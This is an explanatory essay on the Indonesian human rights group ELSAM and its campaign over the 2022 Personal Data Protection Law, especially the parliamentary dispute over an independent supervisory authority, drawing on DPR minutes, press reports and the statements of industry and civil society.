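# ELSAM and Indonesia's 2022 Personal Data Protection Law

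## ELSAM, the bill and how it became law

Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law) is Indonesia's first comprehensive data protection statute. It regulates how companies, individuals and state bodies may use information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over that information. The House of Representatives (DPR) passed it in September 2022, almost 32 months after President Joko Widodo submitted the bill. The Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (Lembaga Studi dan Advokasi Masyarakat, or ELSAM), a human rights group in Jakarta, campaigned on the bill and helped lead a civil society coalition, KA-PDP. ELSAM wanted an independent supervisory authority, strong rights for individuals and narrow exemptions for the state. Comparing the law with those demands is easier than working out how much of the result ELSAM brought about.

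### ELSAM and Wahyudi Djafar

Senior activists founded ELSAM in August 1993, under President Suharto's authoritarian New Order. One of them was Abdul Hakim Garuda Nusantara, who had earlier headed the Jakarta Legal Aid Institute, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ex-Komnas HAM chairman Abdul Hakim Garuda Nusantara dies at 64* (2018). In a chapter of *Reports by Human Rights and Victim Advocacy Organisations in Indonesia* (2013), ELSAM wrote that it was founded because no Indonesian NGO at the time studied how government policy affected human rights or taught human rights to groups that state policies had harmed. Under Suharto it worked mostly on cases outside Java, because officials in the capital were less likely to notice them.

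After Suharto fell in 1998, ELSAM turned to legislation. It campaigned for a truth and reconciliation commission and lobbied the party factions in parliament (the DPR), which passed a law on the commission in 2004. ELSAM and several other groups then asked the Constitutional Court to review clauses that they thought would give perpetrators an amnesty. In December 2006 the court annulled the whole law, which nobody at ELSAM had expected. ELSAM therefore had some experience of lobbying on a bill, and of a partial victory turning out badly, when it began working on data protection.

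Privacy fell within ELSAM's existing mandate. *About ELSAM*, a profile by the Australian study-abroad consortium ACICIS, states that ELSAM was founded to protect civil and political rights, and human rights in general. By 2022 its research fields included the overlap of human rights with business and technology, according to Asia Society's *The Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)*.

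Wahyudi Djafar spoke for ELSAM on the bill, at first as deputy director of research. The profile that accompanies his talk *Data Regulation Legislation in Indonesia* lists privacy, freedom of expression and security sector reform as his subjects, along with many human rights cases before the Constitutional Court. With that background, he probably read the bill with the state in mind as much as the technology companies. On 12 March 2020, sixteen days after the government had presented the bill, he spoke at a conference that ELSAM co-hosted at Universitas Gadjah Mada. The student newspaper Balairung Press reported that the keynote speaker was Meutya Viada Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary committee handling the bill. ELSAM therefore had some access to the committee early on, although speaking at the same conference is weak evidence of anything more. By July 2021 Djafar was executive director,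 and the news site VOI carried his complaint to reporters that he had never seen an accountable report showing that anyone had resolved a data leak.

### Data protection before 2022

Indonesia's constitution does not mention personal data. Article 28G(1) gives everyone a right to protection of their person, family, honour, dignity and property, and to security from threats. When the government presented the bill, it treated data protection as part of "protection of the person". Its written explanation to parliament, *Penjelasan Pemerintah mengenai Rancangan Undang-Undang tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), also cited Article 28H(4), which protects private property from arbitrary seizure, as a constitutional basis for the bill.

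Before the 2022 law, Indonesia had no general statute on personal data protection. The government counted 31 laws and regulations with rules on personal data, including the statutes on human rights, electronic transactions, population administration, banking, health, consumer protection, public information and telecommunications. *What Can We Expect of Indonesia's PDP Law?* (Nugroho and Syarief 2023) also lists a 2016 communications ministry regulation on data in electronic systems, a 2019 home affairs regulation on access to population data, and consumer protection rules from the central bank and the financial services regulator.

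CFDS's *Tantangan Implementasi dan Penguatan Kerjasama Lintas Sektor Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2022), a booklet from a digital policy centre at Universitas Gadjah Mada, puts the number at 30 and notes that the rules could not work together until someone reconciled the definitions and governance arrangements of different sectors.

Article 75 of the PDP Law keeps the older rules in force as long as they do not conflict with the new law.

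### The basic concepts

When a hospital keeps a patient's file, the patient is the data subject, the person the data is about. The hospital is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the file. If an outside company stores the file on the hospital's instructions, that company is a processor.

The version of the bill that the President sent to parliament in January 2020, the DPR's *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor … Tahun … tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), used "data owner" where the final law uses "data subject". The older term fit the argument that personal data is property. Edmon Makarim, one of five experts at a hearing on 1 July 2020, defended that view. He said that if he photographed a member of parliament, copyright law would treat the picture as his, but the face would still belong to the member. The DPR (2020) recorded his warning that people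 could own their data while somebody else held it.

In the 2020 bill, a controller was the "party" that controlled data processing and determined its purpose. The definition in the final text, the DPR's *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor … Tahun … tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2022), names persons, public bodies and international organisations, acting alone or jointly. The change was limited, since a separate article of the 2020 bill already counted public bodies as controllers. In both versions, a public body is an executive, legislative or judicial institution, or another body with state functions, that gets at least part of its money from the national or regional budget. The term also covers non-governmental organisations funded by public money, donations or foreign sources, so an advocacy group could count as a public body.

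A supervisory authority oversees compliance, hears complaints and imposes sanctions. Its position matters more when the state is itself a large data controller. Aqil (2021) reported in *Activists demand swift passage of data protection bill* that the personal data of more than 279 million Indonesians appeared for sale on a hacking forum in May 2021, and that the data reportedly came from the national health insurance system. Under the 2020 bill, the communications minister would have supervised data protection, so the ministry would have had to investigate other ministries as well as leaks from its own systems.

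Most of these concepts came from abroad, above all from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union has applied since 2018. Part of their appeal was commercial. The bill's explanatory notes describe data protection as helping cross-border trade and investment, and the minister told parliament that 132 countries already had such laws, including Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand. At the July hearing, Agus Sudibyo, another of the experts, relayed the view that the GDPR, though imperfect, had to serve as the model for other countries, and he judged the bill's standard to be more or less close to it. He warned that Google, Facebook and the other large platforms had resisted the GDPR while it was under discussion but were then the best prepared for it, while many European firms struggled, and he feared that Indonesian firms would too.

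Both the Indonesian law and the GDPR require controllers to report a data breach within 72 hours. Article 20 of the final text lists six legal grounds for processing data, from consent to legitimate interest, which correspond closely to the six in the GDPR. The 2020 bill had made consent the rule and the other grounds exceptions, so the text moved towards the European model on this point during the negotiations. *Personal Data Protection Bill ratified on 20 September 2022*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, also finds that portions of the law mirror the GDPR.

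### How a bill passes

The President sends a government bill to parliament (the DPR) with a letter naming the ministers who will negotiate it. For the PDP Bill, these were the ministers of communications, home affairs, and law and human rights. The leaders of the DPR and of its party factions then assign the bill to a committee, in this case Commission I, which deals with defence, foreign affairs and communications. The ministers present the bill to the committee, which invites outsiders to public hearings before it debates the text.

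The factions then list their proposed changes in a numbered "inventory of issues", the DIM. Members of the committee and government officials form a working committee, the Panja, and go through the list item by item. Once they agree on a text, the bill goes to a plenary vote of the DPR. The President signs the approved text, the government publishes it in the State Gazette, and government and presidential regulations later set out the details.

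A law needs the joint approval of the DPR and the President, so neither side can outvote the other in the Panja, and one disputed item can hold up everything else. The DPR (2024) later released Panja minutes that open with Samuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a director-general at the communications ministry, telling members that they had got "stuck" at number 53 and offering a presentation to bring the two sides back to a common understanding.

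An outside group can try to influence a bill by lobbying the ministry while officials are drafting, testifying at a hearing, persuading a faction to put a proposal in the DIM, or briefing individual members during the Panja. It can try again when the government writes the implementing regulations. The later routes may matter most because the wording changes there, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

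### From draft to law

Accounts differ on when work on the bill began. Aqil writes that it had been under way since 2014 and that the bill was on the list of priority legislation for 2015–2019, while Nugroho and Syarief say work began in 2016. In both accounts, the government spent years on the bill before parliament received a text. Djawanews' *Draf RUU Perlindungan Data Pribadi Telah Selesai* (2019) reported that the communications minister, Johnny G. Plate, said on 30 December 2019 that the draft was finished and needed only the President's letter.

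| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Work on the bill begins |
| 24 January 2020 | The President sends the bill to the DPR |
| 3 February 2020 | DPR and faction leaders assign it to Commission I |
| 10 February 2020 | Commission I decides to take it up promptly |
| 25 February 2020 | The communications minister presents it for the government |
| July 2020 | Commission I holds public hearings |
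| Autumn 2020 | The Panja begins its meetings |
| Late 2020 to 2022 | The DPR repeatedly extends the deliberations |
| 20 September 2022 | The plenary passes the bill |
| 17 October 2022 | The President signs the law and it enters into force |
| 17 October 2024 | The two-year transition ends |

The presentation on 25 February 2020 took an hour. Plate noted that this was the first bill the new cabinet had sent to parliament and hoped it would also become the cabinet's first law, according to the minutes of the DPR (2020).

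After hearing the five experts on 1 July, the committee met associations of hospitals, online retailers and financial technology firms on 6 July, along with the US-ASEAN Business Council, according to minutes from the DPR (2024). The telecommunications association ATSI followed on 9 July. Its slides, *Dukungan Industri Telekomunikasi dalam Penerapan Prinsip Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), welcomed the bill in principle and then set out operators' concerns.

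The ministry and the lawmakers were still negotiating in November 2021, when they disagreed over who should control the supervisory authority. Why the delay ended is open to argument. In 2022 a hacker using the name Bjorka published data from government and state company applications, and the vote on 20 September took place during that affair. Nugroho and Syarief report that observers saw the law as a reaction to the leaks. The leaks may well explain the timing of the vote, but they cannot explain the wording of a text that the Panja had been negotiating for about two years.

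The law took effect on 17 October 2022, and the official text appeared the next day, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Highlights of Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law* (2022). Controllers and processors had two years to adapt, the same period as in the 2020 bill. Ten provisions of the final text leave details to government regulations, and Article 58 leaves further rules on the supervisory body to a presidential regulation. In September 2023, almost halfway through the transition, Nugroho and Syarief found that none of these regulations was ready.

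### Three kinds of evidence

ELSAM's own papers and statements are the best source for what it demanded and when, but a poor source for what effect those demands had. In its 2013 account of the truth commission campaign, ELSAM wrote that its efforts "resulted in the approval" of the 2004 law, but it offered no evidence from inside parliament. Such claims are sometimes right, but an advocacy group has every reason to believe them about its own work.

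The parliamentary minutes record who argued for what. At the February 2020 meeting, for instance, Nurul Arifin of the Golkar party asked whether the state could use personal data in the public interest without being sanctioned. ELSAM had a similar worry about state exemptions, but nothing in the question ties it to ELSAM, and a member could have thought of it just by reading the bill. The minutes also leave out anything people settled in private.

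The law adds a chapter on the supervisory body and drops a chapter of the bill that would have let business associations write codes of conduct for controllers. The two texts do not show who wanted either change, or why.

None of these sources proves influence on its own. The case for ELSAM is strongest where all three together show that ELSAM made a specific demand, a member or official took it up in the negotiations, preferably citing ELSAM, and the wording then changed to match. Even then, the idea may have come from the GDPR, an expert witness or another organisation in the coalition. The minister's speech after the vote is little help. ANTARA's *Pengesahan UU PDP tandai era baru tata kelola data pribadi di Indonesia* (2022) reports that Plate thanked the party factions, academics, practitioners, industry associations, the media and the public for their contributions, a list that could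 include ELSAM but does not name it.

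## What ELSAM asked for in its papers, hearings and coalition statements

ELSAM began writing about privacy years before parliament had a bill to debate, and state surveillance was one of its early subjects. In *Protecting privacy rights from wiretapping*, an opinion piece for The Jakarta Post, Djafar (2013) discussed law enforcement agencies' heavy use of wiretaps. He pointed out that the Constitutional Court, in its review of the 2008 law on electronic information and transactions, had told the state to adopt a single, central rule on wiretapping. The same reasoning applies to databases, because citizens cannot easily tell which intrusions the law permits when each agency follows its own rules.

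### The papers

In 2013, ELSAM published *Tata Kelola Internet yang Berbasis Hak* (roughly, "rights-based internet governance") in a series on the internet and human rights. The study, by Saptaningrum and Djafar, examined common problems in Indonesia's internet governance and their effect on human rights. A 2014 paper by Djafar and Komarudin covered online privacy. In 2016, Djafar and colleagues proposed a data protection policy from a human rights perspective. Legal scholars cited their study for its count of Indonesia's scattered data protection rules. A later paper by Djafar and Santoso covered the concepts, instruments and principles of data protection.

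The campaign continued to argue that the rules were scattered. In Kompas.com's *House, government urged to ratify draft private data protection bill* (2022), Djafar named four regulations, on health information systems, electronic systems and transactions, personal data in electronic systems, and electronic government. He said that such rules overlapped and did not fully adopt the principles of data protection. They also did not deal with sensitive data or make clear what help people could expect after a leak.

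Under a human rights approach, the state is both the guarantor of privacy and one of the parties best placed to violate it. ELSAM's main demands follow fairly directly from this. The approach is weak evidence of ELSAM's influence, though, because the government also based its explanation of the bill on constitutional rights.

### Why the authority had to be independent

In May 2019 the communications ministry was still planning an independent commission. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan (Samuel in the parliamentary minutes), the director-general responsible for the bill, said it would resemble the European Union's data protection authorities, except that the government would choose its members (The Jakarta Post, *Govt to set up independent body to protect personal data*, 2019). He wanted professionals such as lawyers and engineers on it, and no politicians. Djafar, who attended the same discussion,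 pointed to the Philippines in reply. He said the president and the senate there had formed the regulator, and the commissioners turned out to be people close to the president who "didn't qualify for the positions".

Djafar worried that a president could fill a commission with allies even if it was independent by law, and he said the senate's role in appointments had not prevented this. He did not tell the newspaper what selection procedure he would have trusted. He correctly predicted that the commission could prolong the deliberations, because the DPR might disagree with the government about it.

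The bill that reached parliament eight months later had no commission and left supervision to the minister. Ghaliya (2020), in *Data protection bill*, reported Djafar's complaint that it also treated offenders unequally. On his reading, the government faced only administrative sanctions, companies also faced fines, and individuals could go to prison. "There is no equality before the law there," he said, and called an independent body "a must" to avoid an abuse of power.

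An independent body would not have fixed the unequal penalties, since it would only have changed who enforced the law. But the lack of independence and the unequal penalties made each other worse, because a ministry that leaked data would have risked only an administrative sanction, and another ministry would have decided whether to impose it.

Djafar suggested that the government could give the job to an existing body instead of creating a new one. He named the Ombudsman, which monitors public services, and the Central Information Commission, which monitors how the government meets the public's right to information and rules on disputes between citizens and public bodies. His model was the United Kingdom, where one office handles both freedom of information and data protection. Both Indonesian bodies had some experience of holding officials to account, but they would have needed a new mandate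 over private companies. He also named Singapore and the Philippines as neighbours that had set up independent bodies, less than a year after he had used the Philippines as a warning. That made the Philippines an awkward example, though the two remarks are compatible if he approved of the institution and disliked the appointments.

Two members of Commission I, Willy Aditya of the NasDem party and Yan Permenas of Gerindra, shared ELSAM's position. They told Ghaliya that the law needed an independent authority because state institutions could misuse data too. Willy said so on 25 February 2020, the first day of the deliberations, when the government presented the bill. ELSAM had long been publishing on the subject and may have helped him reach this view, but neither man credited ELSAM in the article.

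Djafar gave his clearest reason for wanting an independent authority at a November 2021 panel discussion, *Ensuring effective implementation of Indonesia’s Personal Data Protection Law*, when the dispute over the authority had stalled the bill. ANTARA quoted him as saying that independence mattered because the authority would supervise data processing by the government as well as by private companies. A regulator inside a ministry has a conflict of interest when it investigates the government.

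He added that an independent supervisor would help Indonesia's law count as equivalent to other countries' laws. A government interested in trade could accept this argument without sharing ELSAM's distrust of the state. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate, and the Commission considers whether a country has an independent supervisor.

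Other speakers on the panel were more specific than Djafar about what independence requires. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, an international digital rights group, drew five conditions from the GDPR:

- freedom from outside influence
- no conflicts of interest
- sufficient resources
- competent staff
- control over its own budget

Sih Yuliana Wahyuningtyas, a legal scholar at Atma Jaya Catholic University, said it would be very bad if the data protection authority built its own app and processed people's data with it. Conditions like these are easier to check against a legal text than the word "independent", which the ministry had also used for a commission whose members the government would pick.

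### Rights that people could use

The 2020 bill already gave people a right to sue for compensation over violations of their personal data, but ELSAM questioned whether anyone could win such a case. Djafar described the difficulty in VOI's July 2021 article *The Law On Personal Data Protection Is Necessary And Important*. If a database leaks and one of the people in it later loses money to a fraudster, that person must show that their own data was in the leak and that the leak caused the loss to get compensation. Djafar said the data that leaked and caused the harm might not belong to the plaintiff. Victims would struggle to prove the connection because the evidence is on somebody else's servers.

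He wanted the authority to close that gap by carrying out a forensic investigation, establishing whose data had leaked and presenting its findings to the court as evidence for the claim. On this view, the demands for an authority and for rights were almost the same demand, since a right to compensation is little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. This is also why Djafar complained so often that nobody had published an accountable investigation of a leak, which left victims with no evidence to bring to court.

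The telecommunications association ATSI wanted to change the same right in the opposite direction. Its *RUU Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), a set of slides for a parliamentary hearing, proposed leaving the definition of a violation and the procedure for compensation to a government regulation. It also argued that a leak caused by cybercrime should not count as a violation if the controller had made efforts to protect the data. This is partly fair, since no company can stop every attack. But many large leaks involve an outside attacker, so a loose version of the rule could have left most victims with no claim. Victims would also have needed a forensic investigation to challenge the company's account of its own security.

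ELSAM added a demand about children in October 2021, after an alleged leak of complaints held by the Indonesian Child Protection Commission. According to VOI's *Data At KPAI Is Tampered With, ELSAM Asks For The PDP Bill*, Djafar asked the DPR and the government for special rules on children's data, based on the rights of the child. The 2020 bill already listed children's data among its "specific", or sensitive, categories, so he was presumably asking for rules on how controllers should treat it.

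### Limits on the state's exemptions

Data protection laws let the state set aside some rights, for example to stop a suspect from deleting a police file. ELSAM wanted any such exemption to be set by law, necessary and proportionate. This means that legislators have written the power down in advance, the state has no less intrusive way to reach its purpose, and the intrusion is in proportion to what it achieves. The 2020 bill allowed exemptions only to implement a statute, but one of them covered the "public interest" in running the state, which could include most of what a government does.

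During the pandemic, ELSAM signed a joint letter to the communications ministry, *Open Letter PeduliLindungi*, about the government's Covid-19 contact tracing app. The other signatories included the digital rights network SAFEnet, the human rights group KontraS and Indonesia's representative to the ASEAN human rights commission. They asked the ministry to formally investigate a security incident, report on it and make the system more secure. They also asked the government to protect privacy in any later contact tracing and to be as transparent as possible about how it did so. The signatories did not ask the state to stop tracing infections, so the letter is consistent with a limited exemption, under which the state may collect data for a serious purpose but has to protect the data and account for how it uses them.

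ELSAM's press work gave less attention to exemptions than to the supervisory authority. In the coalition statements that VOI and Kompas.com reported in 2021 and 2022, Djafar pressed for speed, public participation and a supervisory authority, and exemptions did not come up. That may have been sensible, because newspaper readers can see why someone should investigate a leak, while the wording of an exemption for state administration is much harder to campaign on. But lawmakers who followed ELSAM mainly through the press would have heard little about its demand on exemptions.

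### The July 2020 hearings

ELSAM was not among the five experts heard at the public hearing on 1 July or the hospital and business groups heard on 6 July. The internet providers' association, APJII, joined ATSI on 9 July with its own slides, *Tanggapan dan Rekomendasi bagi RUU PDP* (2020).

According to DPR minutes, Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, a deputy chair of the committee, said at a meeting on 1 September 2020 that the July hearings had included experts, academics, NGOs and associations, and that NGOs and associations had also sent written comments. ELSAM would have been a natural choice given its prominence on the subject, but he named no organisation, so his remark does not establish whether ELSAM testified that month or sent a paper.

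Business groups' involvement is much better documented. The Asia Internet Coalition's *AIC Submission on Indonesia’s Draft Indonesia Personal Data Protection Law* (2020) dates from April, three months before the hearings. The coalition, an association of large technology companies, addressed it to the communications minister and also named the chair of Commission I and Pangerapan at the top, so its comments were meant for both sides of the negotiation. When the online retail association idEA testified on 6 July, it brought staff from Gojek, Tokopedia, Shopee and Lazada.

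The companies supported a law in principle but wanted a less strict one. Slides for the 6 July hearing, *Masukan atas Rancangan Undang-Undang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), proposed taking financial data out of the sensitive category because the financial sector already had strict rules. They also proposed accepting implied consent in some cases, exempting data that companies had already collected and reconsidering criminal penalties. The proposal on financial data reflected the companies' central disagreement with ELSAM, which thought that relying on sector rules was the problem, while the companies saw those rules as a reason not to add more.

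ATSI sought to limit individual rights the most. It wanted to delete the right to delay or restrict processing and the right to move one's data to another provider, and to treat biometric data as ordinary personal data. It asked for new exceptions to people's rights where a contract required the processing, and in disasters, epidemics and other emergencies. It also wanted lower fines, no prison terms and a transition of at least three years. It argued for the longer transition on the grounds that the EU had allowed two years and telecommunications operators had then faced many legal actions.

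The hospital association PERSI raised practical objections that were hard to dismiss. It told the committee that a general right to deletion would conflict with the rule that hospitals must not erase entries in a medical record. Staff instead cross out a mistake so that it stays legible, add the correction and sign it. PERSI also doubted that anyone could collect fresh consent from the nearly 200 million members of the national health insurance scheme. Yet it agreed with ELSAM on two points. It asked for firmer rules on compensation and, according to minutes from the DPR, pointed out that the bill gave people no right to refuse processing at the outset.

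The most important overlap was on the authority, which ATSI and idEA both wanted to be an independent commission. The same request appears in the 6 July slides. Pressure for independence therefore came from both human rights groups and the companies the authority would regulate, which makes it harder to credit ELSAM with any movement on the issue.

They meant different things by independence. idEA proposed a commission on which the communications ministry, the national cyber agency, businesses, associations and civil society groups would all be represented and act as checks on one another. ELSAM wanted independence because the body would have to investigate ministries and companies, both of which would have had seats under idEA's plan.

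### KA-PDP and the data leaks

ELSAM campaigned both under its own name and through the Personal Data Protection Advocacy Coalition (KA-PDP). In March 2022, VOI listed 29 members of the coalition. A few, such as SAFEnet and ICT Watch, specialise in digital issues, but most do not. The others include two branches of the Alliance of Independent Journalists, several legal aid groups, Indonesia Corruption Watch, the election group Perludem, an environmental law centre and a research institute of Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's largest Muslim organisation. This range suggests that activists had come to see data protection as a general civil liberties issue, though it is weaker evidence of how much work each member did. Djafar spoke for the coalition in its statements of September 2021, January 2022 and March 2022, so its public position is difficult to tell apart from ELSAM's.

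Most visibly, the coalition issued statements when leaks reached the news. The security company vpnMentor found that e-HAC, a Health Ministry app for Covid-19 tests and tracking, had put about 1.3 million people's sensitive data at risk. The ministry said it was investigating and asked the public to delete the app. On 1 September 2021, Djafar argued in VOI's *Leaking E-HAC Application Data Is Evidence Of The Personal Data Protection Bill* that without a law it was unclear what controllers had to do, what rights people had and how to handle a leak.

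Four months later, a seller on the hacking site Raid Forums offered 720 gigabytes of files that appeared to come from the same ministry and cover about 6 million Covid-19 patients. The files reportedly included photographs, scans and test results. The coalition responded on 8 January 2022 with a press release, reported by Kompas.com, in which Djafar repeated the case against the existing regulations and said that there had "almost never been" an accountable investigation of a leak in the public sector. This time he explicitly asked for an independent authority.

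Both incidents supported ELSAM's argument, because a ministry held the data each time. They were stronger evidence for an independent supervisor than for Djafar's other claim, that a law would reduce leaks. A law can give an agency a reason to secure its servers only if someone can penalise the agency, and that again depended on the supervisory authority.

The leaks also put the coalition in an awkward position, because each one was a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the bill was held up mainly over the authority, the issue on which ELSAM least wanted a bad compromise. In September 2021 the coalition called for faster deliberation, but also for the active participation of all stakeholders and attention to the quality of the text. In March 2022, after the speaker of the DPR had listed the bill among 13 priorities, the coalition asked parliament and the government to reschedule the talks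 and pass the bill soon, again with public participation and attention to quality.

This was a rather soft negotiating position. The coalition did not say in either statement that it would prefer no law to one with a weak authority. Djafar had told the news agency ANTARA in July 2021, in remarks that VOI carried, that the DPR and the ministry ought to be able to find common ground, although the DPR wanted an independent body and the ministry wanted to keep it within the ministry. The coalition had good reasons to avoid an ultimatum. People had little protection while the bill was pending, and ELSAM had seen the entire truth commission law struck down after challenging parts of it in court. But officials who heard these appeals could reasonably conclude that the coalition would accept a compromise.

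They reached one in September 2022. It put the agency under the President, and the communications minister told reporters not to call it independent, as The Jakarta Post's *Critics question data protection authority in privacy bill* (2022) reported. On 8 September, twelve days before the plenary vote, Djafar called the bill "good enough" in The Jakarta Post's *President to control new data protection agency* (2022), but said it was not comprehensive because of concerns about how effectively the government would implement it.

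## The supervisory authority in the parliamentary record and the law

Article 58 of the 2020 bill left supervision to the communications minister and the details to a later government regulation. The final law replaces the minister with an "institution" that answers to the President. The ministry and the DPR argued over this change for about a year and a half.

### How one article held up the bill

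In January 2021 the Panja got stuck on item 53, which covered a person's right to have data moved from one controller to another. Members largely accepted the right itself. When talks resumed on 6 April, Bobby Adhityo Rizaldi of the Golkar party asked who would write the detailed rules, according to House minutes. He asked whether people could make a request by phone or only by letter, and whether a hospital would have to hand over the whole medical file or just a summary. He did not want to settle all the rights and duties and then reopen them once the supervisory authority's role became clear.

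Pangerapan, who led the government's team, agreed that Article 58 was the key and suggested jumping ahead to it. Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, who chaired the Panja, thought the rest would take a few weeks after that and hoped for a law by June.

In the inventory of proposed changes, NasDem had asked for an independent institution under the head of state that would answer to the DPR, while Golkar had proposed no changes to the ministry's text. Almasyhari said Golkar had come to support an independent authority during the discussions. Christina Aryani, also of Golkar, added that she had already asked for one when she read out her faction's opening views, which the DPR heard on 1 September 2020. By 8 April 2021, members were describing all nine factions, including the President's own party, PDI-P, as united against the ministry's position.

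### The government's case

Pangerapan argued that the ministry was already doing the job. Its officials had dealt with a leak at the online marketplace Tokopedia and had worked with Malaysia on another case. He said they could only send Tokopedia a warning letter because the existing law did not let them impose fines. On this view, the ministry needed stronger powers, and a new body would not fix the problem.

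He also asked who would take responsibility. He said the DPR could have its own body if it wanted one, but then nobody should blame the government for the next leak. He doubted that a commission could do the work, because data protection would need investigators and forensic specialists. The only existing commission he could think of with a full operational structure was the one that runs elections. He added that a body as powerful as the anti-corruption commission would be "expensive".

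On 8 April he addressed the conflict of interest. DPR RI's *Risalah Rapat Panitia Kerja RUU tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi (PDP)*, the minutes of that session, record him saying that the ministry would never investigate another ministry as such, but would investigate that ministry's data centre, whose head is a director at most, and its data protection officer. He added that Parliament could summon the government if anything went wrong, and that the Ombudsman already watched over public services. His answer is reasonable if the problem is a badly secured server, but less so if a minister ordered the misuse of data or refused to pay for security.

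The government's wording also moved further from what the DPR wanted. The version of Article 58 that Pangerapan read out on 6 April required "professional and independent" supervision by the minister, who would make the decisions with advice from a committee of officials, academics, practitioners and civil society groups. Sturman Panjaitan of PDI-P asked Pangerapan to stop reading out things that members had never received. The revised version Pangerapan presented two days later required "professional and accountable" supervision and dropped the committee. The minutes record no reason for either change.

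### The DPR's case

Most members based their arguments on the fact that the state would be one of the largest data controllers. Sukamta, of the Islamic party PKS, counted 34 ministries and guessed that hundreds of public bodies handled personal data. Junico Siahaan of PDI-P called self-supervision "oranges eating oranges", an Indonesian expression for preying on one's own kind. Siahaan also thought other countries would take Indonesia more seriously if it had an independent body.

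Pangerapan weakened his position when he mentioned that the officials then handling data cases belonged to the third echelon, the middle management of the civil service. Almasyhari pointed out that Zudan Arif Fakrulloh, the director-general in charge of the population register, was in the room and belonged to the first echelon. He asked how a third-echelon official would discipline a director-general, let alone a minister.

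Rizaldi's argument was more technical and in some ways better. He said that Singapore and Malaysia could keep the supervisor under the government because their laws covered only private companies. The GDPR requires an independent supervisor because it also covers public bodies. He thought Indonesia could choose either model but could not combine the scope of one with the supervisor of the other. Aryani objected that Indonesia no longer had a choice because the DPR had promised a law that covered everyone.

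Members also had reasons that had little to do with human rights. Rizaldi saw data as a new source of economic growth and wanted companies to have access to mediation before anyone took them to court. Taufiq Abdullah of PKB considered an independent body absolutely necessary and thought it would protect the government from suspicion. If a ministry decided a sensitive case, people would assume that officials and business had colluded.

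On 8 April Almasyhari read out the DPR's own draft, which proposed a Personal Data Protection Authority, with the working name OPDP, free from the influence and power of the government. The table compares this draft with the government's revised draft and the final law.

| | Government draft, April 2021 | DPR draft, April 2021 | PDP Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Communications minister | OPDP, a separate state institution | An institution that the President designates |
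| Answers to | The President, as a cabinet member | The President | The President |
| Appointment | No separate members | A government panel shortlists, the DPR selects, the President appoints | Left to presidential regulation |
| Term | None | Five years, renewable once | Left to presidential regulation |
| Removal | None | On listed grounds, with a role for the DPR | Left to presidential regulation |
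| Budget | Not mentioned | State budget and other lawful sources | Not mentioned in Articles 58 to 61 |
| Deadline for setting it up | None needed | Two years after promulgation | None |

The DPR draft also had weaknesses. It allowed dismissal for "low" performance without defining the term, and it left the OPDP's organisation to a presidential decree. Sukamta worried that such a powerful body would itself need supervision and proposed a second board above it. Still, the draft was the most detailed plan for an independent authority that either side put forward in the April sessions.

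### Looking for ELSAM in the minutes

Neither ELSAM nor the coalition comes up in the minutes of 6 and 8 April, but members' main arguments resemble Djafar's. Members and Djafar both worried about a ministry investigating other ministries, complained that nobody had resolved earlier leaks, and mentioned how the law would look abroad.

But members had other sources for these ideas. The committee's support staff had given them a three-page comparison of the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore and the GDPR, and they kept referring to familiar Indonesian commissions. On 6 April, Aryani recommended the competition commission, KPPU, as a model because it was free from the government's influence and answered to the President. The DPR's draft used nearly the same words two days later. It also made a stake in a broadcasting company grounds for dismissal, which makes sense only if somebody had copied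 the passage from existing Indonesian rules on broadcasting. Almasyhari crossed it out when a colleague noticed.

ELSAM's more distinctive ideas would be better evidence of its influence, but no audible speaker raised them. No one suggested giving the supervisory role to the Ombudsman or the Central Information Commission, as Djafar had in 2020. Pangerapan did mention the Ombudsman, but to argue that Indonesia already had enough oversight. No one argued that victims would need the authority's forensic findings to win compensation in court.

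This does not rule ELSAM out. The recording failed to capture what two members, T.B. Hasanuddin and Muhammad Farhan, said on 8 April. DPR RI's *Risalah Rapat Panitia Kerja RUU tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2024) lists the Panja's session of 14 January 2021 as closed. Members also openly planned to bargain elsewhere. Jazuli Juwaini of PKS proposed that the committee's leaders and faction representatives meet the minister, and Almasyhari suggested talks over the evening meal during Ramadan. If someone passed on an ELSAM paper at one of these meetings, the minutes would not show it.

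ELSAM may also have helped less directly. Rachel Maryam Sayidina of Gerindra told Pangerapan that his arguments did not answer the public's worries about independence. ELSAM had done a good deal to publicise those worries, which may have made it easier for lawmakers to maintain a position that many of them already held. Its work could therefore have affected how long the DPR held out more than what the DPR believed. This seems plausible, but it is close to impossible to prove from the record.

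### The failed talks of 2021 and the deal of 2022

The two sides seem to have come close to an agreement that spring. On 1 July 2021, Almasyhari told the press that the DPR and the government had reached an understanding on a body that would answer directly to the President. He said Pangerapan's team had then presented something very different, and he accused the team of being inconsistent and not serious (IndonesiaSatu, *Pemerintah Dinilai Tak Konsisten RUU PDP Terancam Deadlock*, 2021). This is the DPR's version. Pangerapan may have thought he had agreed to less, or the minister may have overruled him.

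The ministry held its position for some time. When President Joko Widodo ordered the two sides to finish the bill, Aryani replied that it was up to the government to act, because it still wanted the authority under the communications ministry. VOI's *Responding To Jokowi's Order To Immediately Complete The PDP Bill* also reports her objection that a body could not be independent if it sat under one of the ministries it had to monitor. The President could presumably have ended the dispute by instructing his own minister, and it is not clear why he did not do so sooner.

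On 6 July 2022, Meutya Hafid, who chaired Commission I, announced that the two sides no longer had sharp differences. They had agreed to leave the creation of the body to the President, according to IndonesiaSatu's *RUU PDP Segera Disahkan Meutya Hafid Alhamdulillah Semua DIM Sudah Selesai Dibahas* (2022). Only drafting checks remained, and VOI's *Only Synchronization, The PDP Bill Is Targeted To Become A Law* (2022) gave August as the target for passage. The deal came before the Bjorka leaks dominated the news that September, although earlier leaks may have contributed to it.

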